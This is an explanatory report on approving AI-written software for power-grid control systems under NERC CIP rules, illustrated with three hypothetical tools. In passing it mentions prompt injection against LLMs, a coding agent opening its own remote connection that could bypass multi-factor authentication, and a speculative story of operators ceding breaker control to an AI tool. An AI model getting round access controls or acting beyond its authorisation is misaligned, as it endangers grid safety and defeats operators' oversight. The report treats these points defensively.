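# Deploying AI-written software around power-grid and industrial control systems

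## What is being decided, and about which systems

An electric utility uses some computers for office work such as billing, reporting and email, and others to open circuit breakers, hold voltages steady and show operators the condition of the grid. Engineers call the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from ordinary information technology (IT). The same distinction applies at waterworks, pipelines, refineries and factories.

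Before a utility deploys a new program in or near its operational technology (OT), someone has to decide whether to allow it, and on what evidence. Utilities have made that decision for decades, mostly about products from specialist vendors. By late 2026, an AI model could just as well have written the program from an employee's description of what they needed.

### From the control centre to the substation

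A transmission grid consists of high-voltage lines and the substations that join them, where transformers step the voltage up or down and circuit breakers connect or disconnect the lines. Operators in a distant control centre monitor and control this equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). The US standards agency NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes a typical layout, in which a control server polls the field sites at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. The server stores and displays the readings and sends the operators' commands to the sites. Utilities usually run an energy management system on top of SCADA. It uses the readings to estimate the state of the whole network, works out which lines would overload if another one failed, and helps to set each generator's output.

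In the substation, a remote terminal unit (RTU) collects measurements and passes commands to the equipment. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a control program and sets outputs. A protective relay monitors the current and voltage on a line and trips the breaker when it detects a fault, typically within a tenth of a second. According to NIST, most such devices have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control centre. They need this because a fault can wreck a transformer long before the control centre's next 5-second poll.

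A bad program inside a substation can do damage before anyone in the control centre sees a reading change. Losing the ability to monitor and control the grid is also dangerous. In an example from NIST, this happens when a disruption hits the microwave network that carries a transmission SCADA system's traffic. A large generating unit could then go offline and a substation could lose power, and the resulting imbalance could spread into blackouts that affect refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

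### Why OT is unlike office computing

An office server that hangs can usually be restarted with little disruption. In operational technology (OT), a restart is often unacceptable because the physical process the computer controls cannot stop. Operators schedule outages days or weeks ahead, and NIST calls for exhaustive testing before anything goes live. Office IT puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first, while OT puts human safety first and the physical process second. NIST rules out any security measure that impairs safety. For example, a screen that locks after five idle minutes is sensible in an accounts department, but in a control room it is a hazard because it can delay an operator who has to open a breaker in an emergency.

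NIST says OT components usually last 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for IT components. Many older devices have no memory or processing power to spare for modern security software, and some lack encryption, error logging or even passwords. Patches arrive late because both the vendor and the owner have to test them, and the operating system may no longer be supported. An owner who installs third-party software without the vendor's approval can also lose the vendor's support.

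All of this conflicts with people's tendency to use AI coding tools by generating something quickly, running it, seeing what breaks and asking for a fix. Failures during this process do little harm in an office but are unacceptable in a live substation.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe where a computer sits between the machinery and the office. The model grew out of research on factory automation at Purdue University. The levels below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies.

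| Level | What sits there | On a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Sensors, breaker mechanisms |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLCs, RTUs, protective relays |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA, operator screens |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and support | Historians (databases of past readings), energy management applications |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Outage reporting, billing, planning, email |

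The scheme fits a grid only loosely. It classes SCADA as "local" supervision, although one system may oversee a whole region, and utilities differ over where the energy management system belongs. Still, the level number roughly indicates how much stands between a software fault and a moving piece of equipment, with less in between at lower levels. It is a poor guide to influence, though, because a program at level 4 can cause a switch at level 0 to move if a person follows its recommendation.

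### Why staff now build their own tools

By early 2026, models were writing most of the code at AI companies. Anthropic said that AI generated 70% to 90% of its own code, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026). People were also delegating larger tasks. In a sample of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 25.6% had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). That figure is rough because a model estimated the task times and the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their queries.

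Other employers moved more slowly. LeadDev, a publication for software managers, surveyed 400 engineers in 2026 and found that most teams used AI for a quarter of their code or less, and that large organisations were more cautious. A utility's software department is probably more like those teams than like Anthropic, but it may never see the tools in question.

OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, and that about 20% of them were knowledge workers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. The best evidence on how often such people succeed with coding agents comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which used a model to classify about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026.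 A session counted as a verified success if the user met the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, 34% were verified successes for people in software occupations and 29% for everyone else.

Knowing the subject mattered more. Across all sessions with a clear goal, novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least an intermediate grasp of it. An outage coordinator who knows exactly which interruptions belong in a regulator's report is therefore well placed to get a working tool from a coding agent, even if they have never written a program.

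The same study found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to build) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (how to build it), which should worry whoever has to approve that tool. The coordinator chose what the report contains, but the model probably chose how the program handles a missing timestamp, and the coordinator may not know that there was a choice. Anthropic also could not see what happened to the code afterwards. "Success" in its data means that people got what they asked for, which is a lower standard than being fit for use at a utility.

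Evidence from the power industry is thinner. The Virginia, Maryland & Delaware Association of Electric Cooperatives presents AI to small cooperatives, which are short of staff and money, as a way to automate routine tasks and analyse data without coding skills. Outside the industry, *How AI Coding Changes IT* (Basgen and Frain, 2026) describes two non-developers at a college who built a facilities information system and a campus-wide platform for managing privileged access. This was consequential software, since privileged access means administrator rights on other systems. The work took a few months and about $1,000 in AI subscriptions. Their motive was the backlog of software problems that, as they put it, will never become projects. Utilities have such a backlog too.

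### Code, running models and agents

"AI in the grid" can mean several things, and people argue past each other because they have different ones in mind.

AI-written code is ordinary program code written entirely or mostly by a model. The model's role ends once the code is finished. The code that runs is fixed text, which a reviewer can read line by line and a tester can run repeatedly. Given the same inputs and starting state, it produces the same result. It carries the familiar risks of software: wrong formulas, unhandled cases, security holes and flawed libraries. The new risk is that perhaps nobody at the site has ever understood it. The code does not change by itself, but the systems and data around it may, as when someone renames a data field or replaces a transformer.

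An AI system in operation is a model that itself runs in production. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance work. CISA places predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3, and large language models (LLMs, the kind behind chatbots) mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data from the OT network.

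Reviewers can learn much less from the source code here. A model can become less accurate as conditions diverge from its training data. An LLM can produce a plausible but false reading, and it may answer the same question differently another time because developers usually build in some randomness. An attacker can hide instructions in the text that the model processes, a technique called prompt injection. Operators can also rely on the system so heavily that they lose the skill of working without it. CISA says LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions for OT. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

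An AI agent is a model with tools and credentials that let it take actions by itself. It carries the risks of any running model, plus the risk of whatever damage its credentials permit. In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, Tom Alrich, who writes about the security standards for the North American grid, argues against giving agents control of grid systems. Alrich reasons that people accept a technology's risk when they can assess it beforehand and trust the supplier to fix serious faults that turn up later. An LLM meets neither condition, in Alrich's view, because nobody can trace through its internals whether it will one day act on a false emergency and cut power to a line, and a patch against one bad behaviour gives no assurance against a slightly different version of it. Alrich does not object to a model that only advises an authorised person.

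Alrich also says that the grid needs 100% certainty, but that standard is too strict. Protective relays occasionally misoperate, and utilities accept this because they know roughly how often it happens and why. For an AI agent, it is hard to establish a failure rate that will hold in untested situations. The exemption for advice also seems a little generous, because it relies on a person to check the advice, and people check less carefully when advice is nearly always right.

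AI-written code should be treated as a separate case mainly because it meets Alrich's two conditions far better. A reviewer can examine the code before release, and a corrected line stays corrected at least until someone asks a model to rewrite the file.

One project can still involve more than one of these. A coding agent writing a PLC program is an agent while it works, with whatever access the engineer's laptop has, and only code remains after it finishes. Reviewers who examine only the finished code miss the weeks when the agent may have had a path to the control network.

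### Three example tools

Three hypothetical tools make the decision concrete. An AI model wrote all of them, and none has a model inside it when it runs.

Tool A compiles outage reports from business data such as trouble tickets, customer counts and crew times. It runs at level 4 and is clearly an administrative tool, meaning software for office, reporting, planning or support work that is not meant to monitor or control equipment. If Tool A miscounts, no breaker opens or closes, but the utility files a wrong report, which may be embarrassing and even costly.

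Tool B reads exported SCADA data and drafts switching instructions, which an operator enters by hand. Switching instructions are the ordered steps for taking equipment out of service: open the breaker, then the disconnect switches on either side, then ground the line. The order matters because most disconnect switches cannot interrupt a heavy current, and opening one too early draws an arc that can kill a person standing nearby. The age of the data also matters, because an hour-old export may show a line as dead when it has since been re-energized.

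Tool B is the hardest of the three tools to classify. On a network diagram it looks much like Tool A, with no connection to any equipment, but if the operator trusts its draft, a switch moves. NIST counts monitoring systems as OT even when a person stands between the sensor and the response, reasoning that monitoring is meant to bring about a response. It is debatable whether that reasoning also covers Tool B.

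Tool C is a level 1 PLC program that switches a 60 MVAR capacitor bank at a 138 kV substation. A capacitor bank supplies reactive power (measured in megavolt-amperes reactive, or MVAR), the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but supports the voltage. Tool C connects the bank when the voltage sags and disconnects it when the voltage rises too far, without needing anyone in the control centre to act.

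A short calculation shows how small an error can be. Connecting the bank raises the voltage by a fraction roughly equal to the bank's size divided by the short-circuit capacity at that point of the grid, a measure of how stiffly the grid holds its voltage:

ΔV/V ≈ Q/S

With a short-circuit capacity of 3,000 MVA, the step is 60/3,000, or 2%. Suppose the program connects the bank when the voltage falls to 98% of nominal and disconnects it above 99%. Connecting it lifts the voltage to 100%, so the program disconnects it, the voltage drops back to 98%, and the cycle repeats until a part wears out or a person steps in. This happens because the gap between the two thresholds is narrower than the step, even though each threshold looks reasonable alone. A capacitor also holds its charge for some minutes after disconnection, and a program that reconnects it too soon can send a damaging surge through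 the equipment.

### The order of the decision

The utility first sorts the software by what it can reach and what harm it could do, because this determines how much of the remaining work applies. Next it finds the rules that bind the software. In North America these are chiefly the mandatory NERC CIP standards, whose requirements scale with a system's impact rating of high, medium or low. Staff then separate administrative tools from the control networks and limit what the AI coding tool can access and do while it writes code. They check the code itself only after these steps, and a controller program such as Tool C needs much heavier testing than an office tool. They assemble the results into a case that a named person can use to approve or refuse deployment. An approval covers one version of the software in one setting, so the utility has to renew it when either changes. The utility also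 has to withdraw the software when nobody can vouch for it any longer.

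## Sorting software by what it can reach and what harm it can do

The first step is to sort the software by what it does, what it can reach and what happens when it fails. A program's name is a poor guide, because "dashboard", "assistant" and "reporting tool" describe the project's original purpose, and a coding agent can give any of them a new function in an afternoon. For equipment on the high-voltage grid, part of the sorting is legally required and has fixed thresholds, while the rest requires judgement.

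### Five questions

The reviewer starts with what the tool reads. Reading a file already copied to the business network is mostly harmless. Polling a protective relay directly is riskier because the tool needs a path into the control network. An old device with no processing power to spare may also fail to perform its main function while it responds. The reviewer should also find out how old the data is by the time the tool uses it.

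The next factor is what the tool can write to, whether or not anyone intends it to. This includes indirect routes, such as a shared folder from which the SCADA system imports files, or a database table that another program uses for its settings. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the US grid, has approved a similar principle for whole control rooms. Under FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026), a company that owns transmission lines has a control centre if it is capable of controlling equipment at two or more sites through SCADA, whatever its formal authority.

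The third question is whose credentials the tool holds. A script with no write commands may still run under the account of an engineer who can change relay settings, and anyone who alters or hijacks the script then has that engineer's permissions. This happens easily with coding agents, because the quickest way to get a script working is to use the account that is already logged in.

An engineer can answer all of this from network diagrams and account records, but has to visit the control room to find out how people use the output, because the designer may not know. For example, operators may have started using a weekly summary to decide which equipment to switch.

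Finally, the reviewer asks separately what happens if the tool is wrong, unavailable or misused. If Tool C, the capacitor controller, is unavailable, the voltage sags with no support. If its thresholds are wrong, it may connect and disconnect the capacitor bank all afternoon. An attacker who misuses it can cause either problem at the worst moment.

### The 15-minute test

The mandatory sorting covers the bulk electric system (BES), roughly the part of the North American grid that operates at 100 kV or above. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for it, and FERC approves them for the United States.

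FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) gives NERC's definitions. A Cyber Asset is a programmable electronic device, including its hardware, software and data. It is a BES Cyber Asset if its unavailability, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, adversely affect equipment whose loss would affect the reliable operation of the BES. The utility groups one or more BES Cyber Assets that do a job together into a BES Cyber System, which receives an impact rating.

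The test applies to devices, so a program has no rating of its own. The standards can cover a program on an operator's console but not the same program on an office laptop.

The 15 minutes start when the device misoperates or fails to operate when needed, not when the fault got in. A wrong threshold could sit in a controller from March until a July heat wave and still meet the test, because the harm would follow within minutes of the controller's failure to act.

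A utility also cannot use redundancy to exclude a controller, for example by arguing that a second capacitor bank down the road would take over. This is sensible for software in particular, since the second bank may well run the same program.

### High, medium and low

The standard that sets the ratings is CIP-002. As the regional grid overseer explains in ReliabilityFirst's *CIP low impact from the ground up*, only a BES Cyber System has a rating, but the rating depends on the physical asset that the system is located at or associated with. A badly written program at a small substation therefore rates lower than an excellent one at a large substation. The main thresholds, from NERC's *CIP-002-8* and FERC's audit report, are these:

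| Rating | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| High | Control centres of reliability coordinators, which oversee whole regions; of balancing authorities, which match supply to demand, with 3,000 MW or more of generation; and of operators that control certain critical plants or transmission facilities |
| Medium | Plants of 1,500 MW or more; reactive resources of 1,000 MVAR or more at one location; transmission facilities at 500 kV or above; well-connected substations at 200 to 499 kV; automatic schemes that can disconnect 300 MW or more of customer load; control centres that operate 1,500 MW or more of generation |
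| Low | BES Cyber Systems at other control centres, substations and plants |

A points system measures how well connected a substation is. Each line at 200 to 299 kV counts for 700 points, each line at 300 to 499 kV counts for 1,300, and lines below 200 kV count for nothing. A substation is rated medium if it has more than 3,000 points and links to at least three other substations. One with four 230 kV lines has 2,800 points, so it stays low unless another criterion applies. A fifth 230 kV line would raise its total to 3,500, which is above the threshold.

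The plant and reactive-power thresholds apply only to shared systems that could affect at least the threshold amount within 15 minutes. Suppose a plant has three 600 MW units, each with its own controls. A fault in one set of controls can affect only 600 MW, so those controls rate low. A shared fuel system that could trip all three units puts 1,800 MW at risk, so its controls rate medium. Adding a program to coordinate the three units could thus create a medium-impact system where there was none.

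In late 2026 utilities still work under an older version, CIP-002-5.1a, which has the same thresholds for generation and reactive power. FERC approved CIP-002-8 in March 2026, but it cannot take effect before a related group of standards does. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) expects those standards to take effect in 2028. The new version introduces a 6,000-point threshold for transmission control centres, based on all the lines a centre monitors and controls.

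FERC's then chairman, Willie Phillips, said that the "vast majority" of BES assets were in the lowest category, low-impact, and that the number of low-impact assets would grow, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low Impact Systems* (2023). Utilities must identify the sites that contain low-impact systems, but CIP-002 does not require them to list the systems themselves. A utility could therefore comply and still have no record of which substation controllers run AI-written code. It should keep one anyway, because without it the utility cannot find every copy of a faulty program.

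### Devices that count because of their position

Some devices fall under the standards because they guard a BES Cyber System or share a network with one. Electronic Access Control or Monitoring Systems include firewalls, login servers, remote-access gateways and intrusion detectors. Physical Access Control Systems, such as badge systems, control or log entry to protected rooms. A Protected Cyber Asset is any other device on the same protected network as a BES Cyber System, and it takes the rating of the highest-rated system on that network.

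These categories can include software that seems purely administrative. If a script that deletes former employees' accounts runs on the control centre's login server, for example, a bug could lock out the operators on shift. Tool A, the outage-report compiler, would get a high rating if someone installed it on a spare server inside a high-impact control centre's protected network, even though it would still only count trouble tickets. Moving it out of that network would probably cost less than protecting it there.

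NERC uses the term Transient Cyber Asset for equipment connected to a protected system for 30 days or less, such as an engineer's laptop. The laptop that loads Tool C into its PLC is in this category, and a coding agent may have written the program on that same laptop.

### Sorting by consequence

CIP-002 measures only harm to the reliability of the bulk grid. The worst outcome from Tool B, which drafts switching instructions, is a fatal arc at a disconnect switch, and that might not affect the bulk grid. The 15-minute limit also excludes slow harm, such as when a planning study leads a utility to build the wrong line. A utility therefore needs a second way to sort software, based on harm of any kind.

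Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) divide the uses of AI in utilities into detection, prediction, optimisation and control, and business and customer applications, and then ask how bad a failure would be. Autonomous protection of equipment may need a fallback and a manual mode, while energy reports for customers can tolerate more automation. Their method appears in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, published by Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that works on the security of control systems.

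The type of use does not determine how much harm a tool can do. Even drafting social media posts can carry risk. Stewart and colleagues note that social media has become the main channel for news about outages, and that large grid-security exercises feature malicious posts meant to cause panic. They also warn about a chatbot that helps Southern California Edison's network engineers troubleshoot, because an error in its technical guidance could have serious consequences even though it operates nothing itself.

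The laboratory has also built a self-assessment tool for utilities, Idaho National Laboratory's *COGNITO*, which has five steps:

1. Identify where the organisation stands and what problem it wants to solve.
2. Match the problem to a use case from a catalogue ranked from low to highest risk.
3. Assess the organisation's own risks and readiness, including its data, staff, money and governance.
4. Define what to build and whether to build it, buy it or find a partner.
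5. Choose controls in proportion to the consequences.

The risk analysis in the third step gives a score from 1 to 45 and covers nine kinds of consequence, including safety, continuity of service and damage to assets. Separating the second and third steps is useful because the same application may be reasonable at a large utility with its own test laboratory but reckless at a cooperative with two engineers. The score works better for ranking projects than for deciding whether one is safe enough, because it is not a probability of failure.

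Idaho National Laboratory designed COGNITO for AI systems in operation. Its questions about model theft and poisoned data mostly do not apply to code that runs without a model, but its questions about consequences apply unchanged.

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from the International Society of Automation, instead calls for a "bright line" beyond which no generative AI may act autonomously. Because generative AI's answers vary, the group that wrote the briefing considers it unfit to act alone in a system whose failure could black out a region. The group included Honeywell, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and NERC staff, and the briefing is not the society's official position.

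The briefing ties its levels to the CIP-002 ratings. At high- and medium-impact systems, generative AI may guide an operator, who acts as a "command broker" and makes the decision. It may take limited actions by itself only at low-impact systems. The printed line falls between high and medium, but what generative AI may do by itself changes between medium and low, so a utility that used the line as a quick guide could misread it.

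These criteria allow machine learning to act autonomously at every level, which the group justifies by saying it can be deterministic and therefore testable. This is too generous, because the group also describes such algorithms as adjusting themselves during use, and a test doesn't cover changes made after it. The case for allowing ordinary AI-written code to act autonomously is stronger because its text stays fixed. Such code is also usually short enough for formal methods (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). According to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, some engineers put the practical limit for these methods at about 20,000 lines, and a capacitor controller should need far fewer.

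### Where the three tools fall

Both consequence-based methods concern running models, so the table applies them to the three tools by analogy.

| | NERC | Idaho National Laboratory | *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | Outside, if it stays off protected networks | Business application, low consequence | Controls nothing, so the bright line is irrelevant |
| Tool B | Probably outside for planned work; arguable in real time | Decision-making, high consequence | Acceptable at any level, because a person decides |
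| Tool C | Low-impact BES Cyber System | Control, high local consequence | Lowest level; may act autonomously after normal industry testing |

Tool A remains an administrative tool because its mistakes would reach a regulator long before they could affect a breaker. That would change if managers began sending repair crews based on its counts.

Tool B reads an exported file, writes a document and holds no credentials for any control system, but an operator carries out what it drafts. A reviewer who considered only the tool's own access would approve it as office software.

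Tool B arguably fails the 15-minute test and would therefore fall outside CIP-002. Utilities plan much of their switching hours or days ahead, and the draft has no effect until a person acts on it. If the tool is unavailable, the operator writes the instructions by hand. But the definition does not exempt harm that depends on a person acting, and it covers misoperation as well as unavailability. During a storm, an operator might request a draft and carry it out within ten minutes.

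The most defensible classification of Tool B depends on how it is used. It can reasonably stay outside the mandatory categories if it is used for planned work and someone else checks each draft against live readings. If operators use it in real time, the utility should treat the computer it runs on as a BES Cyber Asset. An auditor might still disagree with leaving the tool outside the mandatory categories for planned work, so the utility should write down its reasons.

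A person makes every decision with Tool B but can still act on bad advice, so the tool is harder to judge than the bright-line criteria suggest. In one of the briefing's fictional cases, an operator sets the load limit for an electric-vehicle charging station on the advice of an AI assistant that relied on a wrong forecast. The station draws more power than is available, and the feeder supplying the area disconnects. A human command broker is present throughout but has nothing to compare the advice with. The fictional investigators conclude that checks against live SCADA data would have prompted an earlier correction.

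Having a person between Tool B and the switch protects people only if that person has independent information. The operator needs to compare each step with the live display, because rereading the export that Tool B used would repeat any error in it. Stewart and colleagues note that workers verify by hand that equipment is locked off and labelled before they work on it (lockout and tagout), because lives depend on it. Tool B should not replace that check. The rest of the approval process should treat Tool B as operational software, even if it never comes under CIP-002.

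Tool C is easier to classify because it operates the switch with no person in between. If the bank matters to reliable operation, the tool meets the 15-minute test, because its failure could leave the voltage unsupported within seconds of when the grid needs the bank. At 138 kV, the bank is generally part of the BES.

Even so, it probably rates low. Its 60 MVAR is 6% of the 1,000 MVAR threshold, and a substation gets no points for 138 kV lines. It could rate higher if planners have identified the substation as critical to the limits on regional power flows or as essential to a nuclear plant, or if the PLC shares a protected network with a higher-rated system.

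The low rating reflects how little the wider grid depends on one capacitor bank, and it isn't evidence that the program is safe. Tool C can still damage equipment while a technician stands nearby. The utility should decide how thoroughly to test it based on that potential harm, regardless of the rating.

If Tool C works well and the utility copies it to 20 substations, a single bug could disable the banks at all of them on the same hot afternoon. Together the banks supply 1,200 MVAR, but each site can still rate low because the threshold counts resources at a single location. When FERC (2026) announced new baseline controls for low-impact systems, it cited the risk of coordinated cyberattacks on them, and a shared bug could cause similar simultaneous failures without an attacker.

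### How a correct classification becomes wrong

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to let Tool A correct wrong times in the outage management system as well as report them. The change takes ten minutes, and the tool keeps its name and classification, but it now has the same problem as Tool B. Dispatchers may use the outage management system to see which repairs are finished, so if Tool A marks an outage as closed too early, a dispatcher could believe that a crew has left a line when people are still working on it.

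Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* lists changes that should reopen a decision about an AI tool, including a new service account, a move from read-only to write access, a newly connected system and the removal of a human approval step. Most of the list also applies to AI-written code. For Tool B, the change to watch for is a button that sends the draft straight to SCADA. The automation society's briefing recounts a speculative story in which operators find an AI tool so reliable that they eventually let it control breakers by itself. Each step toward that kind of control can look reasonable to the people taking it.

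Systems can also be rated too low when nobody adds up the generation they control. FERC staff published the findings of their 2026 audits on October 13, 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber, staff described two arrangements in which one control centre monitored and controlled generation for several registered operators. A parent company that had not itself registered with NERC ran one centre, and a shared contractor ran the other. The combined generation met the medium-impact criteria, but each operator had rated its own systems low, and none of their procedures accounted for the total.

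In a hypothetical case, five operators each have a 400 MW plant, well below 1,500 MW, but a single centre runs all five plants and so controls 2,000 MW. An attacker in that centre, or a bug in its dispatch program, could affect all 2,000 MW even if each operator has calculated its own total correctly.

Auditors had seen similar cases before. In the 2025 audits, some companies left out small generators and batteries on local distribution networks when they rated their control centres. The rule for generation control centres counts these resources even if they are not part of the Bulk Electric System (BES). FERC staff had encountered operators with more than 500 of them, many below 10 MVA each, totalling over 1,700 MVA. In 2024, staff had also told companies to evaluate control centres at one site as a single centre, even if they were logically separated.

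Bringing a generating site online in phases can have the same effect as scattered ownership. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* describes owners of such sites who planned to wait until the last phase before considering registration or CIP-002. One company ran above the BES threshold for more than a year before it registered.

FERC did not blame AI for these errors, although the same report discussed AI tools' access to protected systems. AI-written software could make such errors more common by lowering a contractor's cost of running many small plants from one program. Auditors are likely to keep looking for them, since Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* reports that NERC's 2027 monitoring plan includes aggregation of control under its security risks.

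Utilities need to add up everything that one program, account or control room can move, regardless of who owns it, and repeat the sum when something changes. CIP-002 requires a review at least every 15 calendar months, which suits substations better than software that an employee can rewrite within hours. Utilities should reclassify a program before any new write permission, site or copy goes live.

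## What the rules for the grid require

The NERC CIP standards, the mandatory cybersecurity standards for the North American grid, regulate systems, access to those systems and changes to them. They contain no rule about who or what wrote a program, so they apply to an AI-written program on a device they cover just as they would to one written by an engineer.

Most of the requirements cover only high- and medium-impact systems. Low-impact systems have a short list of duties in a single standard, CIP-003.

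### The versions in force in December 2026

In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), issued on March 19, FERC approved new versions of 11 CIP standards. Their main purpose is to let utilities run control software on virtual machines, several of which can share one physical computer. The new versions do not take effect until July 1, 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026).

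Utilities can adopt the new versions earlier, at 6, 12 or 18 months after FERC's order took effect on May 26, 2026. The first of those dates fell in late November, so some utilities may already be working under the new versions. The rest follow the older versions, which NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition for Approval* lists for retirement.

| Standard | Version in force | Subject | Covers low impact? | Next version |
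|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-003 | 9 | Security policies, low-impact rules | Yes | 10 in July 2028, then 11 |
| CIP-004 | 7 | Staff and access | No | 8 in July 2028 |
| CIP-005 | 7 | Network perimeter, remote access | No | 8 in July 2028 |
| CIP-007 | 6 | Ports, patches, malware, accounts | No | 7.1 in July 2028 |
| CIP-010 | 4 | Baselines and changes | No | 5 in July 2028 |
| CIP-011 | 3 | Protected information (BCSI) | No | 4.1 in July 2028 |
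| CIP-013 | 2 | Suppliers | No | 3 in July 2028 |
| CIP-015 | None yet | Monitoring inside the network | No | 1 in October 2028, 2 in October 2029 |

FERC also approved CIP-003-11 on March 19. *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026), from Ontario's grid operator, IESO, lists July 1, 2029 as the standard's enforcement date in Ontario. The US date is probably the same, since Ontario's dates for the virtualization standards match the US ones.

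Reliamag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities* lists CIP-015 among the standards active in 2026. FERC has approved the standard, but no utility has to comply with it before October 2028.

### Access to protected systems

Under CIP-004, a person needs training, an identity check and a seven-year criminal history check before getting access to a high-impact system, or to a medium-impact one that can be reached from outside networks. The utility must authorise each person's access based on need and check every quarter that the authorisation records exist. When it dismisses someone, it must remove their remote access within 24 hours.

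An AI agent cannot take a training course or pass a criminal history check. Because the standard deals with individuals, a utility that lets an agent into a protected system should tie the agent's access to a named person who has met these conditions. FERC staff examined such access in their 2026 audits and, according to Ampyx Cyber, found AI tools increasingly embedded in protected networks. Utilities generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled access. Staff placed the issue under CIP-004's existing requirements on granting access, revoking it and protecting BCSI, so a utility can hardly justify waiting for rules on AI.

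CIP-005 requires an Electronic Security Perimeter, a boundary around the network that protected systems share. Outside traffic must cross it at identified points, and the utility must document its reason for everything it lets through. Anyone who connects remotely must go through an intermediate computer, with encryption and multi-factor authentication (MFA), a password plus a second proof of identity such as a code from a device.

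NERC currently defines interactive remote access as access by a person using a remote-access program, and excludes communication between systems. A coding agent that opens its own connection during an engineer's session doesn't clearly fit either description. The safer reading is that the engineer is responsible for the connection and all the remote-access rules apply, because the engineer started the agent and it is using the engineer's credentials. Otherwise, a utility could avoid multi-factor authentication by having software open the connection.

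### Changes, patches and suppliers

CIP-010 is the standard that applies most directly to AI-written code. For high- and medium-impact systems, it requires the utility to record a baseline of the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, open network ports, and security patches. A program that a coding agent wrote for the utility is custom software. It is prudent to treat PLC logic as custom software too, because it controls what the equipment does. A utility might argue that PLC logic is instead a device setting, which the baseline does not include.

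Before installing a new version, the utility must authorise the change and determine which security controls it could affect. Afterwards, it must check that those controls still work and update the baseline within 30 days. For high-impact systems, the utility must also test the change beforehand, normally in a test environment, and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

All this testing concerns security. The utility has to show that the change has not weakened the protections required by CIP-005 and CIP-007, such as access rules and password settings. Tool C, the capacitor controller, would pass even with the faulty thresholds that make it connect and disconnect the bank all afternoon, because the fault doesn't open a port or weaken a password.

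CIP-010 also requires a utility to verify where software came from and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier offers a way to check, usually a digital signature. The rule covers operating systems, firmware, commercial and open-source software, and patches, but not custom software. That exemption made sense when custom software meant a script written by one of the utility's own engineers. Now a coding agent may have assembled the same script from packages that no one at the utility has looked at. The rule covers those packages if they are installed as separate open-source software, but any code the agent copied into the program has no signature to check.

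The patching rule in CIP-007 has a similar weakness. A utility must check for new security patches at least every 35 days and evaluate whether they apply. It then has 35 days to install a relevant patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in another way. If a supplier releases a patch just after one check, about 70 days can pass before the utility must install it, and a plan can extend this period.

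These deadlines apply only to software that has a source of patches. Nobody publishes patches for a program that an agent wrote for one substation, so the 35-day cycle never starts. CIP-010 requires a vulnerability assessment every 15 months, but this mostly covers weaknesses in the network, its open ports and its devices. A utility that writes its own software should therefore act as its own patch source. It needs a list of the libraries in each program and someone to watch for faults in them.

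CIP-007 also requires utilities to close unneeded ports, defend against malware, keep security logs and control accounts. Some old controllers cannot do all of this. At present, a utility with such a device can apply for a technical feasibility exception and propose other protections. The 2028 versions replace this process with an exemption worded "per system capability", which lets the utility decide whether a device qualifies. FERC objected that this would remove oversight. It approved the wording but told NERC to write criteria for using it, make utilities report each use and send FERC an annual summary.

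The new version of CIP-010 also moves beyond fixed baselines, because virtual machines can appear, move and disappear within a day. Morgan Lewis expects the largest practical changes under CIP-007 and CIP-010 (*Virtualization in the CIP Environment*, 2026). The more flexible approach is promising for AI-written tools only if the utility tracks which version is running where, which gets harder when an employee can produce a new version in a morning.

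An update to the AI tool itself is harder to classify. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering the CIP-010 baseline. This gap is serious for an AI system in operation, although its effect on AI-written code is indirect. The deployed program doesn't change, but the same coding agent may produce something different at the next request, so a good record with one version of the agent is weaker evidence about the next.

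CIP-013 requires utilities to have a plan for managing the risks that suppliers bring to high- and medium-impact systems. The utility's purchasing process must cover matters such as how the supplier reports incidents, discloses vulnerabilities and proves that its software is genuine, but the standard does not set the contract terms. It is unclear whether an AI company belongs in the plan. The company sells a coding subscription and does not obviously supply the control system, although its product may have written part of it. Including the company takes little effort, and the utility will want to know about a security breach there in any case.

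A FERC rule also directs NERC to strengthen the supplier rules and extend them to certain other network-connected equipment within 18 months of the FERC rule's effective date.

### Protected information and internal monitoring

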